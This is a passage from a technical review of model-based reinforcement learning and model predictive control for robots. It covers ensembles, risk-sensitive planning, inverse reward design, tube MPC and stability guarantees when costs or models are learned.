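$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(z,u) - \alpha\log\pi(u\mid z) + \beta\log\mu(u\mid z)\,\big].$$

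The first term favours actions with a high estimated return, the second keeps the policy varied, and the third, which is new, favours actions that the planner was likely to take. If the planner's distribution has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta=1$, an action of 0.5 incurs a penalty of $0.3^2/(2\times0.1^2)=4.5$ relative to an action of 0.2. A modest overestimate of the return at 0.5 does not outweigh this penalty.

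The restriction applies only to the policy, so the planner can still search freely. It starts only after the value estimates pass a threshold, because restricting the policy too early sometimes stopped the robot from discovering any good behaviour.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks, and on a set of simulated humanoid tasks it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return by the end of training. On seven other tasks, the average gain was small and came mostly from controlling a simulated dog. In two further tests, it made little difference to weaken the restriction to $\beta=0.05$ or to train the policy only to copy the planner, without using $Q$, so most of the benefit seems to come from copying.

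*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to copy the planner. The paper first compares TD-MPC2's policy with its planner. The two performed about equally well on a simple walking robot, but on the running humanoid and the running dog the policy barely improved while the planner did well. On those two tasks, the planner's predicted improvement over the policy's proposals also kept growing during training. When the policy is weak, a value function that describes it gives the planner a poor estimate of what will happen after its plan ends.

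Their method trains the policy to match the planner's action distribution. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run MPPI with some of its plans drawn from the policy, and execute the result.
2. Store the mean and spread of the planner's final action distribution.
3. Train the policy to reduce the KL divergence between the stored distribution and its own.
4. Train a state-value function on targets that follow the current policy through the learned model.
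5. Every so often, plan again from a few old states and replace their stored distributions.

Replanning is necessary because the planner improves and its old decisions become poor examples for the policy. Replanning every training sample would be too slow. Wang and colleagues replan only 0.8% of them, compared with 99% in earlier methods of this type, and report that the policy learns about as efficiently.

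The value targets in the fourth step are computed over only one step. Longer targets would rely less on the value function, but the dynamics model had mainly learned to predict a few steps ahead, and its errors outweighed the benefit. The horizon trade-off therefore arises both when the planner scores its plans and when the targets for the terminal value are computed during training.

Across 42 simulated tasks, the method learned from less data than earlier methods, with the largest gains on robots with many joints. Like the policy restriction, it brings the behaviour that the value function evaluates closer to the planner's own. With either remedy, the planner can still select final states whose values are overestimated, so some optimism will remain even if the policy copies the planner perfectly.

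### Blending several horizons

A planner doesn't have to commit to a single horizon. Bhardwaj and colleagues score each plan with a weighted average of the estimates for every horizon from 0 to $H$. Let $Q_i$ be the estimate that uses $i$ predicted stage costs and then the learned value. The blended score is

$$Q^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lambda^i Q_i + \lambda^H Q_H.$$

With $\lambda=0$ the planner uses only the value function, and with $\lambda=1$ it is an ordinary planner with horizon $H$. Suppose $H=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, and the four estimates for one plan are 10, 8, 7 and 3. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the blended cost is 8.25. An ordinary planner would use only the last estimate, 3, which may be low only because the third predicted state is wrong.

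One run of the model supplies all the estimates. Let $\hat{Q}_i$ be the learned value of the state and action at step $i$, and let $A_i = \hat\ell_i + \gamma\hat{Q}_{i+1} - \hat{Q}_i$, which measures how far the predicted step disagrees with the learned values. Then

$$Q^\lambda = \hat{Q}_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(\gamma\lambda)^i A_i.$$

MPAIL2 blends estimates similarly to compute its training targets, but this method also uses the blend to choose actions. Training starts with a high $\lambda$, while the value function is poor, and lowers it as the value function improves. This matches the bounds, in which a better terminal cost favours a shorter horizon. A designer could shorten $H$ instead, but only in whole steps and without the blend's averaging, which removes some of the random variation in the estimates.

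Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on a pole on a cart, an arm inserting a peg and a robot hand turning a pen, each with a deliberately wrong model. They report results comparable to a planner with the true model, even when the errors were severe. Blending helps most when the value function and the model have different errors, because if both overestimate the same plan, any average of them will too. EfficientTDMPC, described in the next section, also averages over horizons.

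### Overfitting the plan to the model

A planner can overfit much as a statistical model can. A curve with many parameters can pass through every noisy data point and still predict badly. Similarly, a longer horizon adds steps to the plan, which gives the planner more small errors in the dynamics model to exploit.

Suppose 256 plans of 50 steps have equal true costs, and the predicted cost of each step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in a plan's total cost then has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the lowest predicted total is about 2.0 below the true cost. If the planner applies a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the standard deviation falls to 0.23 and the underestimate to about 0.6.

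Discounting future costs shortens the effective horizon without changing $H$, because steps far in the future, where predictions are worst, have little influence on the choice. Hamze and colleagues say they discount their truck's future costs for this reason, since both the measurement noise and the errors in predicted traffic grow with each step. They did not test the truck without a discount, so the discount's contribution is unknown.

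The discount reduces the influence of real future costs just as much. At 0.9 per step, a fall or a terminal cost 50 steps ahead counts for only 0.5% of its full value. Heavy discounting can therefore cause the same failure as the hopper's short horizon, which left a later fall out of the plan. Whether discounting helps depends on how fast the predictions become unreliable compared with how late the important consequences arrive. The surrogate costs of Jain and colleagues are another way to make a short horizon workable.

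### Training costs on predicted states

A learned cost is usually trained on real states, but the planner applies it to predicted ones. After several prediction steps, the two can differ considerably. *HaM-World* describes two ways repeated prediction goes wrong. Distinct states may become too similar for the cost to distinguish, or the predictions may leave the region covered by the cost's training data.

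One remedy is to train the cost function on the dynamics model's predictions. The model predicts the states that follow from a recorded sequence of actions, and training fits the cost of each predicted state to the cost the robot actually incurred at that step. *HaM-World* trains its reward function on states predicted one step ahead, and also trains the dynamics model to stay accurate over several steps. Wang and colleagues train their value function on states predicted several steps ahead, with targets computed from the real observations.

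Suppose the model of the point on the line predicts that the point moves only 80% as far as it really does. A planner with the correct cost, $(x-1)^2$, would then move the point from 0 to 1.25, because the model predicts that this movement ends at 1. For recorded movements from 0 to 1, the model predicts an end position of 0.8. A cost trained on those predictions has its minimum at 0.8, so the planner moves the point from 0 to exactly 1.

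This correction works only for similar plans. From a start at $x=0.5$, the model predicts 0.9 for a movement that actually ends at the goal, so a single cost can't be right for both starts. The cost also has to change whenever an engineer retrains the model, because with the old cost, a model that predicted movements correctly would make the planner stop at 0.8. A cost trained on predictions from recorded actions would also be unreliable for the subgoals that CEM produced in the experiments of Caselli and colleagues, since those subgoals matched no recorded state.

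## How can a planner take account of its own uncertainty?

A learned cost function outputs a score even for a state unlike any in its training data, with no indication that the score may be unreliable. If a planner could estimate how wrong each score might be, it could avoid plans with doubtful scores, or choose them to collect data. Most planners get this estimate by comparing the predictions of several models trained on the same task.

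### Randomness and lack of data

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from randomness in the system itself, such as gusts of wind, and more data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) points out that the difference matters for exploration, because a robot learns nothing by repeating an action whose outcome is random.

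Several models together can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each of two models simulates the same plan twice with random noise. One model gives costs of 1 and 3, and the other gives 5 and 7. The variance within each model is 1, which estimates the aleatoric part. The models' averages are 2 and 6, and the variance between them is 4, which estimates the epistemic part. The two parts add up to 5, the variance of all four costs.

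A planner's epistemic uncertainty can be about the dynamics or the cost. Acting reduces uncertainty about the dynamics, because the planner observes the result of each action, but uncertainty about the cost stays the same until someone judges that result.

Uncertainty about the dynamics and uncertainty about the cost affect an average differently. Suppose the cost is $(x-1)^2$ and the predicted end position has mean $m$ and variance $v$ across the models. The average cost is then $(m-1)^2+v$, so a planner that minimises the average already favours plans with a predictable end. Averaging over uncertain costs has no such effect. If the cost is equally likely to be $(x-1)^2$ or $(x-3)^2$, the average is $(x-2)^2+1$, and the planner goes to $x=2$ just as it would if that were known to be the goal.

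### Planning with five dynamics models

Chua and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which many later planners build on. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. PETS works as follows:

1. Give each of five neural networks its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded steps. Each dataset is as large as the original but misses about 37% of its steps.
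2. Train each network to output a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty.
3. For each candidate plan, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each particle to a network. At every step, draw the particle's next state from that network's prediction.
4. Average the total reward over the particles, and use CEM to find the plan with the highest average.

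In one version, each particle keeps its network for the whole plan, while in the other it gets a randomly chosen network at every step. Suppose the networks give different estimates of a floor's friction. If a particle keeps its network, the effect of that network's estimate builds up along the plan, as the effect of friction would on a real floor. Switching networks partly averages this effect out.

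On HalfCheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn without a dynamics model. The choice of model mattered more than how the particles moved between networks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by a single probabilistic network, then an ensemble of networks that predict only one next state. Disagreement between networks therefore explains only part of the gain. Chua and colleagues warn that, far from its training data, a network can output any variance, which can disrupt planning.

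PETS averages the predicted reward over all particles, without penalising disagreement between its networks. Each network predicts only a fifth of the particles, so a plan gains less from exploiting one network's error. This protects the planner against errors in the dynamics, but an error in the given reward function would affect every particle alike.

### From several costs to one choice

Let $\hat{C}_i(a)$ be the predicted cost of plan $a$ under model $i$ of $K$. Write $\bar{C}(a)$ for the average over the models and $s(a)$ for the standard deviation. Suppose five models give plan A costs of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10, and plan B costs of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. The choice depends on the rule:

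| Rule | Quantity to minimise | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar{C}$ | 6.0 | 6.6 | A |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | $\bar{C}+s$ | 8.1 | 7.1 | B |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 40% | average of the two highest costs | 8.0 | 7.0 | B |
| Worst case | $\max_i \hat{C}_i$ | 10 | 7 | B |
| Optimism | $\bar{C}-s$ | 3.9 | 6.1 | A |

More generally, a cautious planner minimises $\bar{C}(a)+\kappa\,s(a)$, where $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Here B wins once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.37. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the models:

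$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\hat{C}_i(a)-t\big)\Big\}.$$

The average of the highest $\alpha K$ costs equals the mean when $\alpha=1$ and the worst case when $\alpha=1/K$. Plans A and B tie at $\alpha=0.6$, where the three highest costs average 7 for both.

Adding the standard deviation penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones. Take a third plan with costs of 0, 6, 6, 6 and 6. It costs no more than B under every model, yet its mean plus one standard deviation is 7.2, so the rule selects B. CVaR and the worst case are coherent risk measures, which rule out this mistake. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds such a measure into the value function by applying it, at each step, to the future reward across the plausible values of the unknown model parameters.

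If the five models were equally likely to be right and only the average result mattered, the mean would be the correct rule, and choosing B would be worse by 0.6 on average. Caution makes sense when a bad outcome, such as breaking the robot, does more damage than the cost function reflects. It also makes sense when the average is too low because the search has favoured plans whose costs the models underestimate.

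### Optimism to collect better data

A planner that is still learning may benefit from choosing plans it is uncertain about. If such a plan turns out well, the robot has found something useful, and if not, the new data correct the model.

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, turn this idea into a practical method called H-UCRL. An optimistic planner should search over its actions and over every dynamics model that fits the data, which is normally too hard to compute. H-UCRL instead adds imaginary controls $\eta_k$ to the plan:

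$$x_{k+1}=\mu(x_k,u_k)+\kappa\,\sigma(x_k,u_k)\,\eta_k,\qquad -1\le\eta_k\le 1.$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted next state, $\sigma$ is its epistemic standard deviation, and $\eta_k$ has one entry for each number in the state. The planner minimises the cost over $u$ and $\eta$ together, using an ordinary search, but the robot executes only $u$. Suppose the model predicts that an action will move the point from 0 to 0.5 on the line, with $\kappa\sigma=0.3$. The planner can then use any position between 0.2 and 0.8 as the next state, and it picks 0.8 because that is closest to the goal.

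The benefit of H-UCRL is clearest when exploration is penalised. In one test, a simulated robot had to swing up a pendulum, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for effort. Without the penalty, every method succeeded. As the penalty rose, a planner that averaged over its models increasingly left the pendulum hanging, because small movements were penalised and earned no reward. At the highest penalty, only H-UCRL swung it up. H-UCRL also learned fastest on HalfCheetah, but had no advantage on ordinary reaching and pushing tasks, where the reward already guides the robot.

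The method has a proven limit on how much return it loses while learning, provided the true next state always lies within $\kappa\sigma$ of the prediction. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition without recalibration. The limit also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with episode length. If it doubles with each step, it grows about a millionfold over 20 steps.

Curi and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, which picks one plausible model at random for each episode and plans as if it were true. It did worse than H-UCRL. They suggest this is because different networks may be optimistic in different parts of the state space, so no single network is optimistic along a whole plan. H-UCRL can use the ensemble's full range at every step.

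### Averaging and pessimism in EfficientTDMPC

*Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble mainly to stop the planner from exploiting errors. Its method, EfficientTDMPC, extends Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control (BMPC), in which a policy copies the planner and a value function guides the planner.

The first change is to the planning horizon. BMPC looks three steps ahead and scores a plan by its predicted rewards plus the learned value of the last state. EfficientTDMPC looks six steps ahead and averages the estimates for all six depths:

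$$\hat{J}(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{Q}_h(a_0,\dots,a_{h-1}).$$

Each $\hat{Q}_h$ assumes that the robot follows the first $h$ actions of the plan and then its policy, so the estimates describe different behaviour. Averaging them reduces noise and also means that a plan scores well only if it would still be good when the policy took over early. With averaging, one inflated value at the last state counts for a sixth as much. Bhardwaj and colleagues' blend works similarly but changes its weights as the value function improves.

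EfficientTDMPC also has four networks that predict the next latent state. They start from different random weights but train on the same data. The reward and value networks train on the predictions of all four, so they learn to compensate for the errors of each. Pairing each of the four with each of two value networks gives eight estimates of a plan's return, which the planner averages.

A further change concerns old data, from which BMPC plans again to refresh its policy's training examples. The robot never executes these plans, so no experience corrects them if they exploit an error. EfficientTDMPC therefore subtracts a penalty when it relabels old data:

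$$\bar{Q}(a)-\kappa\,\frac{s(a)}{\sqrt{8}},$$

where $\bar{Q}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight estimates. With the chosen $\kappa=10$, this subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations. Dividing by $\sqrt{8}$ treats the eight estimates as independent, although several share a network. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the uncertainty too small, but report no practical problem. The large value of $\kappa$ may make up for it.

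EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average performance in 57% fewer steps across 14 simulated humanoid tasks and 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Training took about the same time per step, at 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions compared with 45 for BMPC, because EfficientTDMPC sampled 64 plans during relabelling, down from 512.

The ablations, which add or remove one part at a time, used fewer tasks. On five tasks, combining the longer horizon, faster data storage, less compute-intensive relabelling, averaging over depths and the ensemble raised performance over the whole of training by 56%. Adding only an ensemble to BMPC raised it by 10% with two dynamics networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight.

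The team also planned from 512 stored states on each of four tasks and scored the results in the simulator. Plans optimised with one dynamics network and one value network had very high predicted returns but often did worse in the simulator than the policy's own action. Plans optimised with the ensemble had lower predicted returns, which were closer to the simulated results. The simulated score still used the learned value function after the third step, so this test can't reveal errors that all the value networks share.

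#### Where the penalty hurt

The pessimistic penalty helped on tasks that end early when the robot fails, such as walking, but was useless or harmful on others, such as crawling. When a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all future reward, so overrating one action can greatly reduce the total. When failure doesn't end the episode early, a mistake probably loses less reward, and the penalty mostly steers the policy away from better actions that lack data.

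Evers and colleagues therefore use the penalty only for tasks that can end early. They found this pattern on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, and say they haven't yet shown that it holds elsewhere. On the walking task, $\kappa=10$ worked better than 1, 3 or 30. Applying the penalty when the robot acted, as well as during relabelling, did not improve results further on four humanoid tasks.

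### When disagreement is not danger

Penalising disagreement assumes that the models disagree where plans are bad. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this assumption on a simulated robot that had to cross a 10-metre square containing 12 obstacles, four of them moving, without hitting any. The robot could detect only what its distance sensor reached. The planner minimised the final distance to the goal plus $\lambda$ times a risk term, and Wang varied only the risk term. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

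| Risk term | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The models disagreed where movement was hard to predict. Their disagreement had little to do with how close the obstacles were (the correlation was about 0.11). The penalty pushed the robot towards predictable areas, which in narrow corridors could be close to an obstacle.

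The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. If the runs were independent, chance could still explain a difference that large, so the result is stronger evidence that the penalty failed to help than that it did harm. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and costs change abruptly. Disagreement is a more sensible measure of risk when the robot has full information and the dynamics are smooth.

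The collision predictor is a small network trained on records of past crashes. It estimates the risk of collision, which is what the designer cares about, whereas disagreement estimates how well the models have learned the dynamics. Wang recommends testing any risk signal on labelled outcomes before adding it to a planner's cost, and rejecting it if its correlation with those outcomes is below 0.3, which would have ruled out disagreement.

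### Uncertainty about what the designer wants

A planner can also treat the cost itself as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that a designer writes a cost with particular situations in mind, so the cost is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

Suppose the cost of a trajectory is $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$, a weighted sum of features, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The designer writes weights $\tilde\theta$, which may differ from the true ones. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde\theta$ produces in the training environment. The method assumes that the designer probably chose weights that work well there, so the probability that $\theta$ is the true cost is

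$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(-\beta\,\theta^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta).$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ is how plausible each cost was beforehand, and $\beta$ measures trust in the designer. $Z(\theta)$ sums the same exponential over every cost that the designer could have written. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over costs that takes the evidence into account.

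In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and forgets that the robot might meet lava. No behaviour in the training environment touches lava, so the lava feature is always zero there. The weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and $Z(\theta)$, so its posterior equals its prior. The posterior therefore still includes costs that penalise lava heavily, even though the written cost gives it no penalty.

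The planner draws a set of weights $\theta_i$ from the posterior and chooses the trajectory $\tau$ with the lowest worst-case cost, $\max_i\theta_i^\top\phi(\tau)$. In a simulated grid world, this method kept the robot off the lava in most cases where a planner using the written cost drove into it. The method also helped when the robot had no lava feature and had to work from 50 raw measurements. It did less well when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to infer the posterior from behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which is a nonlinear function of the measurements.

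#### Why the worst case needs a reference point

The zero point of a cost matters only when a planner compares several possible cost functions. Suppose the cost has one feature, whose weight is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$. Plan A has a feature value of 2 and plan B has 3, so their worst-case costs are 2 and 3, and a planner that minimises the worst-case cost picks A. If the feature's zero point moves up by 3, both values fall by 3, the worst-case costs become 1 and 0, and the planner picks B.

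Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix this by comparing every plan with a reference. In their tests, the average features of the training behaviour worked best as the reference. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over the whole trajectory. Taking it over the whole trajectory requires a single sampled cost function that penalises every dangerous type of terrain, and a small sample may not include one.

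Preference comparisons don't determine the zero or scale of a learned cost, so the costs in an ensemble may not be comparable. If a planner judges each plan by its highest cost across the ensemble, a member that adds 10 to every plan's cost may always give the highest value, and the other members then have no influence. The planner therefore has to put the costs on a common zero and scale before comparing them.

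#### Between the average and the worst case

Worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the user a choice between boldness and caution. Written for costs, it minimises

$$\omega\,\bar{C}(a)+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a),$$

where both terms use the posterior over costs and $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. In the five-model example with $\alpha=0.4$, plan A wins if $\omega$ is above 0.625, and B wins below it.

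Both methods depend on the posterior, and caution cannot recover the true cost if the prior excludes everything close to it. Computing the posterior also usually requires solving a planning problem for each candidate cost, which is difficult for complex robots. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) makes this faster by inferring the posterior from preferences between demonstrations. It then trains a policy on the same mixture of average and CVaR, and reports large gains over other imitation methods when the demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

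### Choosing what to ask about

The newest of these planners use uncertainty about the cost to decide which behaviour to show a judge. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train ensembles for the reward, the dynamics and the value function, all from scratch, with preferences as the only source of reward. While labels are still available, the planner looks for the plan with the highest

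$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\big(\bar{r}_k+\lambda_r s^r_k+\lambda_d s^d_k\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar{Q}_H+\lambda_q s^q_H\big).$$

Here $\bar{r}_k$ and $\bar{Q}_H$ are average predictions of the reward and the final value, and the $s$ terms measure the ensembles' uncertainty about the reward, dynamics and value. Training adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically. The method then selects clips for comparison whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. Once the labels run out, it stops planning and uses a learned policy to choose actions.

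While labels are still coming in, they can correct any reward estimate that an optimistic planner exploits. Once the label budget runs out, those errors would remain and optimism would do lasting harm, so it makes sense for the planner to stop being optimistic at that point.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using the true reward to generate the judgements. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so both fast learning and good final performance raise the figure.

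| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of clips | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

Two earlier methods that learn from preferences without a dynamics model averaged about 61%. The bonus for uncertain reward deals directly with an unknown cost, but it made almost no difference to the planner. Uncertainty about the reward seems more useful for choosing which clips to compare. The ablations used five runs per task, and results on the harder tasks varied widely, so the small differences in the table are unreliable.

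Nabail and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, if the errors in the value function shrink fast enough. They assume well-calibrated Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with built-in uncertainty estimates, and acknowledge that their neural-network ensembles may not satisfy this assumption.

### Mistakes that every model shares

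All these methods depend on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. But models trained on the same data often make the same mistake, and then they disagree little.

Suppose each model's error on a plan has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. On average, the squared disagreement between $K$ models and the squared error of their mean are

$$s^2=(1-r)\,\sigma^2,\qquad \text{error}^2=\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

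If five models have independent errors, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their disagreement is $\sigma$ and the error of their mean is $0.45\sigma$, so disagreement is a safe guide to the error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the disagreement falls to $0.32\sigma$ and the error rises to $0.96\sigma$, three times the disagreement. Using 100 models instead of five would hardly change either number. A correlation just under 0.9 would explain why disagreement between learned rewards was up to 2.8 times too low in Bakshi and Bose's experiments.

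On the line, suppose one of five learned costs is $-1$ at $x=3$ and the other four have the true value, 4. The average there is 3, so the planner stays at the goal, where the cost is 0. If all five networks instead extrapolate similarly and give values between $-1.2$ and $-0.8$, their standard deviation is about 0.14 and even the worst case is below 0. The planner then goes to the false minimum whether it uses the mean, the worst case, CVaR or a penalty of several standard deviations.

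A search that rejects plans on which the models disagree also selects for their shared mistakes. It keeps the plans on which they agree, including any whose cost they all underestimate. The more plans it tries, the more likely it is to find one of these.

Giving each network a different sample of the data, as PETS does, makes the networks' errors less alike but can't supply information that the whole dataset lacks. The dynamics networks in EfficientTDMPC differ only in their starting weights. If the labels are biased, every network learns the bias. Robust control assumes a bound on the error instead of estimating the error from disagreement between networks, but someone still has to justify the bound. The available checks use information from outside the ensemble, such as records of real collisions or a person's judgement of the planner's plans.

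## What can robust control guarantee when the cost is learned?

Robust control looks for plans that work for every error within a stated limit. Suppose a cart on a track moves according to $x' = x + u + w$, where $u$ is the action and $w$ is an unknown push of at most 0.1 in either direction. The cart must stay between $-1$ and 1.

### Planning for the worst push

The most direct approach is min-max planning, which chooses the actions whose worst outcome is best:

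$$\min_{u}\;\max_{|w_k|\le 0.1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V(x_H),\qquad |x_k|\le 1 \text{ for every permitted } w.$$

If the plan is a fixed list of actions, the cart can drift by another 0.1 at each step. After 11 steps it may be 1.1 away from its predicted position in either direction, so no fixed plan of that length satisfies the limits. A real controller would measure the drift and correct it, so the planner has to search over rules for reacting to what happens, which is how *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2021) defines robust MPC. Searching over all such rules is rarely practical. Even with only the two extreme pushes at each step, there are about a million possible sequences over a 20-step plan.

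Tube MPC fixes the reaction in advance. The planner chooses a nominal path $z_k$ with actions $v_k$, as if there were no pushes, and the cart applies

$$u_k = v_k - \tfrac12(x_k - z_k).$$

The deviation $e_k = x_k - z_k$ then follows $e_{k+1} = \tfrac12 e_k + w_k$. If its size is at most 0.2 now, it is at most $0.1+0.1=0.2$ at the next step, so a cart that starts within 0.2 of the path stays within 0.2 of it. Keeping the path between $-0.8$ and 0.8 therefore keeps the cart between $-1$ and 1. The correction changes each action by up to 0.1, so the plan must keep its own actions within 0.9 to respect an action limit of 1.

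With these tightened constraints, the search is as easy as ordinary planning, but the plan can't use the outer 0.2 of the track even when the pushes are mild. With weaker feedback that removed only a tenth of the deviation at each step, the deviation could reach 1 and the plan would have no room to move.

In the version in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019), the tube has a constant width and the path may start anywhere within 0.2 of the measured position. Constraint-tightening MPC, which *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses for mobile robots, starts the path at the measured position and lets the tube grow. For the cart, the limits on the next three planned positions would be 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825.

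### Making sure there is always a next plan

A plan that respects every limit can still lead to a state from which no such plan exists. A car that plans two seconds ahead but needs three seconds to brake will find acceptable plans until shortly before it hits a wall. A controller is recursively feasible if, whenever its planning problem has a solution at one step, it also has a solution at the next step under every permitted disturbance.

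Designers usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system indefinitely without breaking a constraint. At the next step, the planner can drop the action it has just executed and add one backup action at the end, so it always has an acceptable plan. With disturbances, the terminal set and the tightened limits must leave room for the resulting deviations.

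Stability, meaning that the system settles at its target, also requires a condition on the terminal cost. If the backup controller takes $x$ to $x^+$ with action $\kappa(x)$, then inside the terminal set

$$V(x^+) + \ell(x,\kappa(x)) \le V(x).$$

Control engineers call a $V$ that meets this condition a local control Lyapunov function. With such a $V$, the extended old plan costs less than the original by at least the stage cost just incurred, and the best new plan costs no more than the extended one. Stage costs are never negative, so the total can't fall without limit, and the stage costs must shrink to zero. If disturbances persist, the system settles near its target instead of exactly on it.

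Suppose the cart's stage cost is $x^2$, its backup controller halves $x$ at each step, and $V(x)=px^2$. Without pushes, the condition becomes $p/4+1\le p$, so $p$ must be at least $\tfrac43$, and the backup controller's total future cost is $\tfrac43x^2$. In general, adding up the condition over all later steps shows that $V$ is at least the backup controller's future cost. A learned terminal cost that is too low is the error a planner exploits, and it also breaks the stability proof, although the system may still be stable.

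Terminal sets and costs are hard to design for complicated systems, and practitioners often leave them out. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, analyse the simpler choice of simulating the backup controller for $M$ more steps and adding up the stage costs. One step later, this sum loses its first term and gains a new one at the end. If the stage cost after $k$ steps under the backup controller is at most $C\rho^k$ times the current one, the sum falls whenever $C\rho^M<1$, which for $C=2$ and $\rho=0.9$ means $M\geq 7$.

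Their stability proof also requires a long enough planning horizon and an exact model. Hamze and colleagues tested a truck planner with a similar terminal cost, but it predicted other drivers wrongly and crashed more often when it simulated further ahead.

### Learning a cost without losing stability

In *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) train a controller to imitate an expert and recompute its terminal cost after every update. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the terminal cost is $\tfrac12x^\top Px$, where $P$ solves the steady-state Riccati equation for the linear-quadratic regulator. This is the total future cost if no constraints are active. They derive the derivative of $P$ with respect to the weights and the dynamics, so gradient descent can train both through the planner.

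For the cart with weights of 1 on both the state and the action, $P=1.62$ and each step removes 62% of the remaining distance to the target. If training wrongly lowered the state weight to 0.1, each step would remove only 27%, but the cart would still reach the target. Any positive weights give a stable controller here, because the terminal cost always matches them.

The paper's proposition guarantees that the system is stable and satisfies its constraints from a set of starting states if the model is exact. The guarantee still holds for an inexact model if the prediction error stays below some limit, but the proposition doesn't give a value for that limit. The team also enforces the constraints through penalties, which must be large enough to prevent violations.

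One experiment used an expert's actions to learn the dynamics of seven simulated masses on springs. With a two-step horizon, training found the wrong dynamics for two of them. The controllers still stabilised those two systems, but without a guarantee that they would stay within their position limits. Another experiment tested learned cost weights for ten vehicles driving in a line. Every learned controller kept the vehicles at least 10 metres apart and brought them to the correct spacing of 30 metres, although the weights often differed from the expert's. The method applies only to linear systems whose dynamics do not change over time.

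How much performance does a wrong model cost? Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, bound the total cost $J$ of a planner that treats its estimated linear model as exact and has no terminal cost:

$$J \le \frac{(1+\alpha)\,J^\ast+\beta}{1-\xi-\eta}.$$

Here $J^\ast$ is the lowest possible cost with the true model. The terms $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\xi$ grow with the model error and are zero if the model is exact. The term $\eta$ comes from the short horizon and shrinks as the horizon grows. The bound holds only if $\xi+\eta$ is below 1.

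In the simulated example, the three model-error terms grew with the horizon, and the bound was lowest at a horizon of seven steps. But the real cost was only 0.02% to 0.05% above the optimum and hardly changed with the horizon, so the bound was very loose. The analysis uses the true stage cost, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in a learned one.

### When the error has no known limit

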